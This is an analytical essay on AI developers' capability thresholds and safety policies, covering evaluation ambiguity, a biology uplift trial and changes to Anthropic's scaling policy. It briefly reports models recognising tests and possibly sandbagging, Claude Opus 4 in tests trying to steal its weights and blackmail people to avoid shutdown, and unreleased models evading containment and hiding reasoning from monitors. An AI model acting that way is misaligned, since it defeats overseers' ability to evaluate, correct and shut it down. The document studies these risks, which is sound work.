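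The distance between the two thresholds is hard to measure, and Anthropic's 2023 policy specified it much more precisely than the company's tests could measure it. Anthropic promised a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but in October 2024 it reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not predict capabilities confidently enough, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly at the time.

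### Why a pass says so little

As Karnofsky noted, question sets are better at ruling danger out than at detecting it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the knowledge these questions test is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

An invented example shows how such a test loses its value. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, dangerous models pass the test 99 percent of the time, and harmless models pass 20 percent of the time. A fail then cuts the chance of danger to about 0.1 percent, and a pass raises it to about 35 percent. Now suppose harmless models have learned enough biology to pass 90 percent of the time. A pass then raises the chance of danger only to about 11 percent. A fail would still be reassuring, but few models would fail.

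This had happened to much of biology testing by 2025. Early that year, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on 350 virology questions, and every model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 percent. Test-makers can write harder questions, but METR observes that models seem to beat most new benchmarks within months.

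### What developers have declared

Developers publish their findings in system cards and risk reports. The table shows what they declared as models came near a capability threshold.

| Date | Model | Capability | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Crossing not determined; stronger safeguards applied |
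| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Help for novices with biological threats | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Help with the same four kinds of weapon | Early-warning threshold reached; crossing undecided |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | Help for novices with biological threats | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
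| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattacks | Early-warning threshold reached; critical level not reached |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating AI research | Not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Known weapons | Treated as crossed |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Novel weapons | Not crossed, but a less clear judgment than before |
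| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Known and novel weapons | Treated as crossed for known weapons, not for novel ones |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical cyberattacks | Not ruled out |

No entry in the table records a test that proved a model had crossed a threshold. Even for known weapons, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would "treat" its models as having the capability.

Anthropic had expected to reach this position. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing its level 3 safeguards while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. It switched them on for Opus 4 and kept testing, and said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous questions and answers as they appear, and more than 100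 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a model's very large weights.

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI rated High for biological risk. The test results were mixed. The model was below the median expert on laboratory procedures, and outside experts found that it did not significantly help with designing new biological threats. OpenAI explained the rating by saying that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements since then, each minor in isolation, could together carry a model across it. A company that compared each new model only with the previous one would miss this cumulative change.

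Google DeepMind reached a firmer conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In August 2025, it found that the model had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to set off the early warning. It added safeguards, continued its analysis, and concluded by November that the model had not reached the critical level.

Google DeepMind rewrote the threshold in September 2025. The old version covered significant help that substantially increased the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. The new one covers help that adds expected harm "at severe scale". The company said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025).

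Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the early warning for these weapons, although it did better than Deep Think on a test of DNA cloning and about as well on virology. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place anyway. The company thinks the new threshold better matches real-world harm, and it may be right. But it keeps the details of its attack scenarios secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in the result came from the model and how much from the new wording.

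Anthropic also revised the wording of its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to track the danger better. The next month it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but it still thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" attackers with plenty of resources.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR's outside review found that the verdict relied mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test of this capability that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Experts can still rule out help with novel weapons by watching a model fail, as poor scores on question sets once ruled out help with known weapons. Tests run by experts will also stop providing that evidence if later models succeed at them.

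### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

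Anthropic didn't name the trial it described, but the description fits the largest published trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

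The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

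| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result, though the AI group had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

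The result surprised many experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to complete the core tasks. METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results.

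They had some reason to, but the trial doesn't rule out substantial help. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6 to 17 percent. Karnofsky suggested that a chance above 10 percent might count as substantial, which is well inside that range.

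The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants did the tasks separately and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so finishing the tasks is much easier than making a weapon. But a determined attacker might use the models better. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

METR counted four new leading models during the trial. Google DeepMind used preliminary results from the trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, although the participants had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, six months after the last session.

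METR suggests running large trials about every six months to check the quick tests that developers can run on each model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading set of biology questions, but it took four people more than a year. A developer might also be offering a dangerous model for months before the next trial. METR thinks that may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once it has let people download the model.

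### The threshold for AI research

Tests of whether AI can automate AI research have become ambiguous too. In March 2025, Anthropic divided this capability into two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, the company had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

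In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed even the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This made the determination less important, because Anthropic had already done some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

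The policy that Anthropic adopted later that month was also unclear. It referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Those are very different thresholds, since progress also depends on things such as computing power. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains another update to the threshold.

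Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. The jump to Model 2 is large, but someone still has to decide what score would mean that AI is dramatically speeding up progress.

Google DeepMind had a clearer result for Gemini 3 Pro, whose overall score on AI research tasks was well below the early-warning threshold. But the company doesn't try to calculate the harm that automated research could cause, because there is no historical data. Instead, it set its thresholds at levels where its researchers judged, overall, that stronger safeguards were needed.

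### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may do this more often than the company believes.

A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging became common, even a low score would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

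### Acting without certainty

Defenders of capability triggers can reply that the triggers worked despite this ambiguity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models had crossed a threshold. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and recommends the approach to other developers.

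Acting early also has practical advantages. Anthropic said it could develop and refine its level 3 safeguards before it needed them. METR similarly argues that classifiers probably take teams of engineers months to build, and that customers' complaints help developers reduce how many harmless questions the classifiers block.

Those mistakes can have considerable consequences. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to block about 85 percent less, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. By November, the company was dividing access by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong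 biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Precaution also depends on the safeguards being on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than one might infer from the number. The trigger had led to the right response, but the company had not applied it everywhere.

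The precautionary reply is strongest when a single company can afford the safeguards itself. Anthropic could introduce its level 3 protections alone and at reasonable cost, but it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. Those who bear the cost of a safeguard, or lose business because of it, will want better evidence than a company's statement that it could not rule out the danger.

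Developers also don't apply precaution at every threshold. When Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, it treated them as if they had. For novel weapons, it called its June 2026 judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, yet it treated the model as below the threshold. Both decisions may have been reasonable, since a chance of danger can be too small to act on. But Anthropic decided how much doubt was enough in each case, and an outsider could not have predicted its decision from a test score alone.

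## Crossings that a pre-release test misses

Even an accurate test covers only one version of a model, with the tools and computing budget the testers gave it. Danger can cross a threshold after the test without anyone training a new model. It can also cross one before the test, while only the company is using the model.

### When the weakest skill improves

Many harms require several skills. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a model's chances of getting through them are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. As in the expected-harm calculation, we multiply these to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which is 0.081. If the next model raises the last figure to 0.5, the chance of success rises fivefold to 0.405. Perfecting one of the strong skills instead would have raised it only to 0.09. But the average of the three scores rises only from 0.63 to 0.77, so a trigger set at an average of 0.8 wouldn't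 fire for either model.

The pattern was similar in the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. In April 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. The average rose by little more than a third, but complete takeovers went from none to 3 in 10 attempts.

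Weak skills can also catch up quickly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two generations of Google's models. On a mathematics competition, the score rose only from 13.2 to 14.25 out of 15. On a set of visual puzzles, it rose from 41 to 75 percent, passing the human average of 64. The comparison covers just two tests and is meant to illustrate a method. Company policies mostly focus on peaks in particular dangerous skills. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, recommend also tracking the lowest level of a model's general abilities, because a complex attack needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together.

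A skill that holds a model back may be especially likely to improve suddenly. According to the essay *The Shape of AI*, companies concentrate on such weaknesses, as they did with mathematics, and fixing one can move the whole system forward. The LessWrong post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* points out that a long wait for the last skill isn't necessarily reassuring. People have time to study the other skills separately, but those skills keep improving and are highly developed by the time the last one arrives.

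Testing the whole task avoids the problem with averages, but the test stops wherever the model gets stuck. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated network break-ins. A human expert had divided one of these into ten steps, and no model reached the last three. Those steps went untested, so nobody knows whether a model that got past step seven would fail at step eight or finish the attack. Testers could find out by completing the first seven steps themselves and starting the model at step eight. A skilled attacker could also complete the steps that the model can't and let it continue from there.

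### Gains after the test

Testers decide how much computation a model may use on a task, but users may allow it far more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task without changing the model.

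Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these often matter most for a capability threshold. AISI also found that newer models generally gain more from a larger budget, so a test with a fixed budget can become less accurate over time. Gains appear strongest where a model can check its own work, as in hacking, but on a set of health questions every model levelled off within its usual budget.

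Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way of working in steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on a test for general-purpose assistants, concludes that a score obtained with one scaffold isn't a property of the model alone. It cites a 2025 experiment in which better elicitation raised one model's score on programming tasks by roughly 30 percentage points. Such gaps don't necessarily shrink as models improve. The gap grew on harder questions for Anthropic's models, though two leading models from other companies didn't benefit. Newman and colleagues mention an early result in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test involving software vulnerabilities.

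Some of these improvements take very little computing. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip. Without help from a stronger model, they raised a freely downloadable model's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent relative to its starting score. The exercises came from a competition for high-school students and the model is now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. But the experiment shows that an attacker may need little computing to make a developer's original test result out of date.

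Attackers can also retry until a hack works. In the three-stage example, someone who could try the last stage six times would have a 47 percent chance of getting through it, if the attempts were independent. The chance of completing the attack would then be 38 percent, almost as high as with the better model. Wei and colleagues note that some targets prevent this, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. Attackers can retry freely when they have their own copy of a program to analyse.

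### Use inside the company

Many safeguards against misuse take effect when a company releases a model, but its staff may already have been using the model for their own work. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates, saying that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models also appeared to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

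The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A trigger tied to release would never fire for an internal model, even though the model could still break into other systems, sabotage the company's research or speed up the development of its successors.

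The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly covers this gap. It requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, either by pursuing goals of its own or by automating research. However, Anthropic could make that determination long after its staff started using the model.

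### Spread to other developers

Even a good response to a crossing may protect the public only until someone else builds a similar model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. AISI found that both models significantly outperformed the earlier trend.

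OpenAI had added safeguards too, so this capability had spread to another company with a safety policy. But as more developers gain a capability, safety depends more on the least careful of them. If each of five developers independently has a 90 percent chance of protecting its model adequately, the chance that all five do is about 59 percent.

The spread of a capability can increase the danger without changing any model's test score. It raises the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula because more people can get access to the capability, especially if they can download a model. Falling computing prices have a similar effect because more people will be able to afford the large amounts of computation that bring out a model's strongest capabilities.

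No single developer can detect all of this by testing its own models. A trigger for spread would require someone to test other companies' models, especially downloadable ones, and warn the people who have to defend against them.

### Testing again

The standard remedy is to repeat the tests at set intervals and leave a safety buffer for what might happen in between. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that nine of the twelve company policies METR compared in 2025 set requirements for how often to test.

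In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days past the three-month limit in its first policy. The delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, and the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it offers publicly, so the company must reconsider older models too. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analysed.

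Whether these intervals are short enough depends on how fast capabilities grow and how long the response takes. Using the low budget, AISI had estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. With the high budget, the trend was about 60 percent steeper for models released over the past year. If the doubling time shortened in the same proportion, it would be about 2.9 months.

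The table shows how much the time horizon could grow, at each rate, between a test and the time safeguards are working. It uses the delays from the earlier lead-time example, one month for a decision and three months for any safeguards that aren't ready.

| Time between tests | Safeguards | Total delay | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months | Growth if doubling takes 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
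| 3 months | Already built | 4 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 3 months | Still to build | 7 months | 2.8 times | 5 times |
| 6 months | Already built | 7 months | 2.8 times | 5 times |
| 6 months | Still to build | 10 months | 4.4 times | 11 times |

A sixfold buffer in time horizon would be enough in every case except a six-month testing interval with fast growth and no safeguards ready. Having safeguards ready helps as much here as testing twice as often. But the buffer works only if the test measures what the model can do. In AISI's example, a larger budget alone increased the model's time horizon sixfold, so a developer that tested it with the low budget could have used up the buffer before any further progress.

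A six-month interval between tests can therefore be reasonable for steady growth, if the developer already has safeguards prepared and tests the model with at least the tools and budget of a serious attacker. It is a poor defence against a sudden improvement in a skill the model lacked. For that, the developer would also need to retest after changes such as the release of a new scaffold or a large fall in the cost of running the model.

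Even a new version of the same model can make an earlier result obsolete. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind used in power plants and factories. A newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

### Retroactive commitments

Gradual progress also gives people time to get used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post from 2025, proposes that companies should act as if they had written if-then commitments several years earlier. It imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause AI development if models did any of the following:

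- appeared deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to share their developers' goals
- broke out of containment in a toy example
- showed some ability to act as agents

The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, all of these things. It says companies should therefore pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have fully implemented them. In its view, a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to act, even if it's unclear whether the system has crossed one of the lines. A comment on the post suggests that such commitments could help with the "boiling frog" problem, in which people fail to react to a danger because it grows slowly.

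The argument's main weakness is hindsight. Nobody made these commitments in 2020, and someone choosing hypothetical thresholds in 2025 can pick ones that models have already passed. Companies did respond to some of the thresholds they had actually set, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

The imagined lines also differ in quality. "Some ability to act as agents" was a bad place for a pause because it is one ingredient of several kinds of harm, like a single stage of the three-stage attack, and many harmless programming assistants have it. A breakout in a toy example is better evidence, but it justifies an investigation more clearly than a halt to all development. By 2026, however, the incidents Mills described were no longer toy examples. OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements and Anthropic had delayed some training to improve security. These measures were still much less than the pause the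 post proposed.

For deception, the bigger problem is the lack of a response. Newman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4, in tests, tried to steal its own weights and to blackmail people who appeared to be about to shut it down. Anthropic decided this behaviour wasn't a major new risk. The safeguards it introduced with the model were mainly meant to stop people from misusing or stealing it, so they did little to address a model deceiving its developer.

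The post doesn't fill this gap, because it admits nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. Researchers might also never agree, which would leave the pause with no clear end. A more modest rule would require companies to keep their old thresholds on public record. When a model passed one, its developer would have to explain what it had done in response, or why it no longer considered that threshold a sign of danger.

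## What companies promise to do at a threshold, and how the promises changed

When a model crosses a capability threshold, company policies mostly call for safeguards against misuse, security for the model's weights, or a halt. Anthropic published the first such policy and rewrote it in February 2026, in large part because some of these responses are far more burdensome than others.

### What a crossing sets off

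Safeguards against misuse limit what people can get out of a model. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks.

How much security a model's weights need depends on who is likely to try to steal them. RAND, a US research organisation, grades that security on a five-level scale. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that level 4 would protect the weights from theft by states. They add that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, considers level 5 impossible at present.

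A company can halt deployment, which keeps the model from customers but lets staff go on using it, or halt development, which stops further training. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. In March 2026, Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies with such policies, but by then Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to halt.

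### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this escape clause. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering them would then add little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

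The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also shows several smaller retreats before the rewrite:

| Date | Earlier promise | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Level 3 safeguards for a model that can do half of a set of self-copying tasks | Such a model prompts only more testing and faster preparation |
| March 2025 | Define each level before building models at the level below | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |
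| May 2025 | Level 3 security that stops all insiders except those working for a state with great skill | Security need not stop any sophisticated insider |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It argued, for instance, that the weapons danger at level 3 came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. It also added thresholds in the same period, including its first for AI research. But it relaxed the rule on insiders in the same month that it activated level 3 security for Claude Opus 4, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had changed the rule to correct a mistake or for its own convenience.

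### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the idea that the company would keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic described a collective action problem: if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

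The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep level 3 safeguards or better | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
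| Help with novel weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses and warn policymakers about specific threats | Show the same for well-resourced groups, probably with RAND level 4 security |
| AI systems with the access and skill to commit serious sabotage | Publish their capabilities, the monitoring and the risk | Show that they won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
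| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test the models' alignment | Show that states, insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

The recommendations call for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of controls because Anthropic had found lists too rigid. Anthropic conceded that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. According to Williams and Freund, it kept all its existing safeguards but no longer promised the stronger ones. It published the stronger safeguards as goals in a roadmap, and it publicly grades its progress but does not treat the roadmap as binding.

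Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which covered entry-level research work, two weeks after reporting that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. It kept the higher threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

By July, the definition had become much longer. It can be met either by models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by a doubled rate of progress. If computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. A doubled rate fits two such years of progress into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

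Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. If progress would have slowed sharply without AI, but AI kept it at the usual 9-fold, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because other forces might keep cancelling out the boost from AI. That case might still worry an outsider. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

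### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what Anthropic's competitors are doing. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is as good. It will also make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has introduced at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying.

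These promises apply when one company clearly leads the race or when every company is careful. They don't require a delay when several companies are close together and one is careless or secretive, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. They are also hard to activate because companies know little about one another's unreleased models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their safeguards conditional on what other developers did before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for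 the industry as a whole, because they do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

Under its old clause, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company waits for evidence that the others have strengthened their safeguards, they may all leave their own unchanged.

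### Why a costly response discourages a declaration

A company loses more by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold when the response is expensive. Suppose the company expects to lose $2 billion in business and reputation if outsiders discover an undeclared crossing, and puts the chance of discovery at 10 percent. Its expected loss from staying silent is then $200 million. Declaring the crossing costs less than that if the response is a $50 million safeguard, but more if it is a delay that costs $1 billion. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 50 percent before declaring the crossing and accepting the delay cost less than silence.

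Ambiguous test results make it easier for even honest staff to stay silent about a possible threshold crossing. Anthropic cited the incentive to stay silent as a reason for its rewrite, and Williams and Freund agree that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare crossings that would require very burdensome measures or even a pause. A company can reduce this incentive by making undeclared crossings more likely to be discovered or by making the required response less burdensome. Anthropic did some of the former, through regular risk reports and some outside review, but it did much more to ease the required response.

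In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the research threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

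Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner traces the statement through successive drafts of the company's share prospectus. The October draft had warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. In early November, Anthropic added that this had already happened.

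This is some evidence that companies are more willing to declare a crossing when the required response is less demanding. The old policy had a very similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and staff generally understood that crossing it would require security against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing or coming close to it. However, Anthropic may have had other reasons to declare the crossing. Companies can face legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus, and METR had just published its doubts.

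The declaration also prompted little new action. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". It had launched the planned security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it reached its goal for finding jailbreaks in October. Doing this work early was good preparation, and the trigger had largely served its purpose in Anthropic's own plan before the declaration. But the policy required the company to slow down after the declaration only if it judged that it had a clear lead or that all its rivals were safe.

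Outsiders also can't easily check the basis for the declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky argues that thresholds worked when they set a target that was ambitious but achievable. Protecting Anthropic's models against jailbreaks required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build classifiers into the products and keep them fast, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners offering the models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like its policy,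 although he isn't sure the result justified the effort.

He thinks the effect on security was mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, which he welcomes, but it also concentrated effort on protecting the weights, perhaps at the expense of broader defences. Staff were confused about whether the level 3 standard required something achievable but not very ambitious, or something too ambitious to be reasonably achievable.

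Karnofsky says the higher levels did harm. In his account, the company based their requirements on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them in time. Some could be met only by pausing development, and these distorted the company's planning and its judgment of how dangerous its models were. Karnofsky says a unilateral pause was never a main goal of the original idea. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

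### The charge of broken trust

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but he complains that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it did not keep. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Safety-minded people weighed such assurances when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's new promises are statements of intent.

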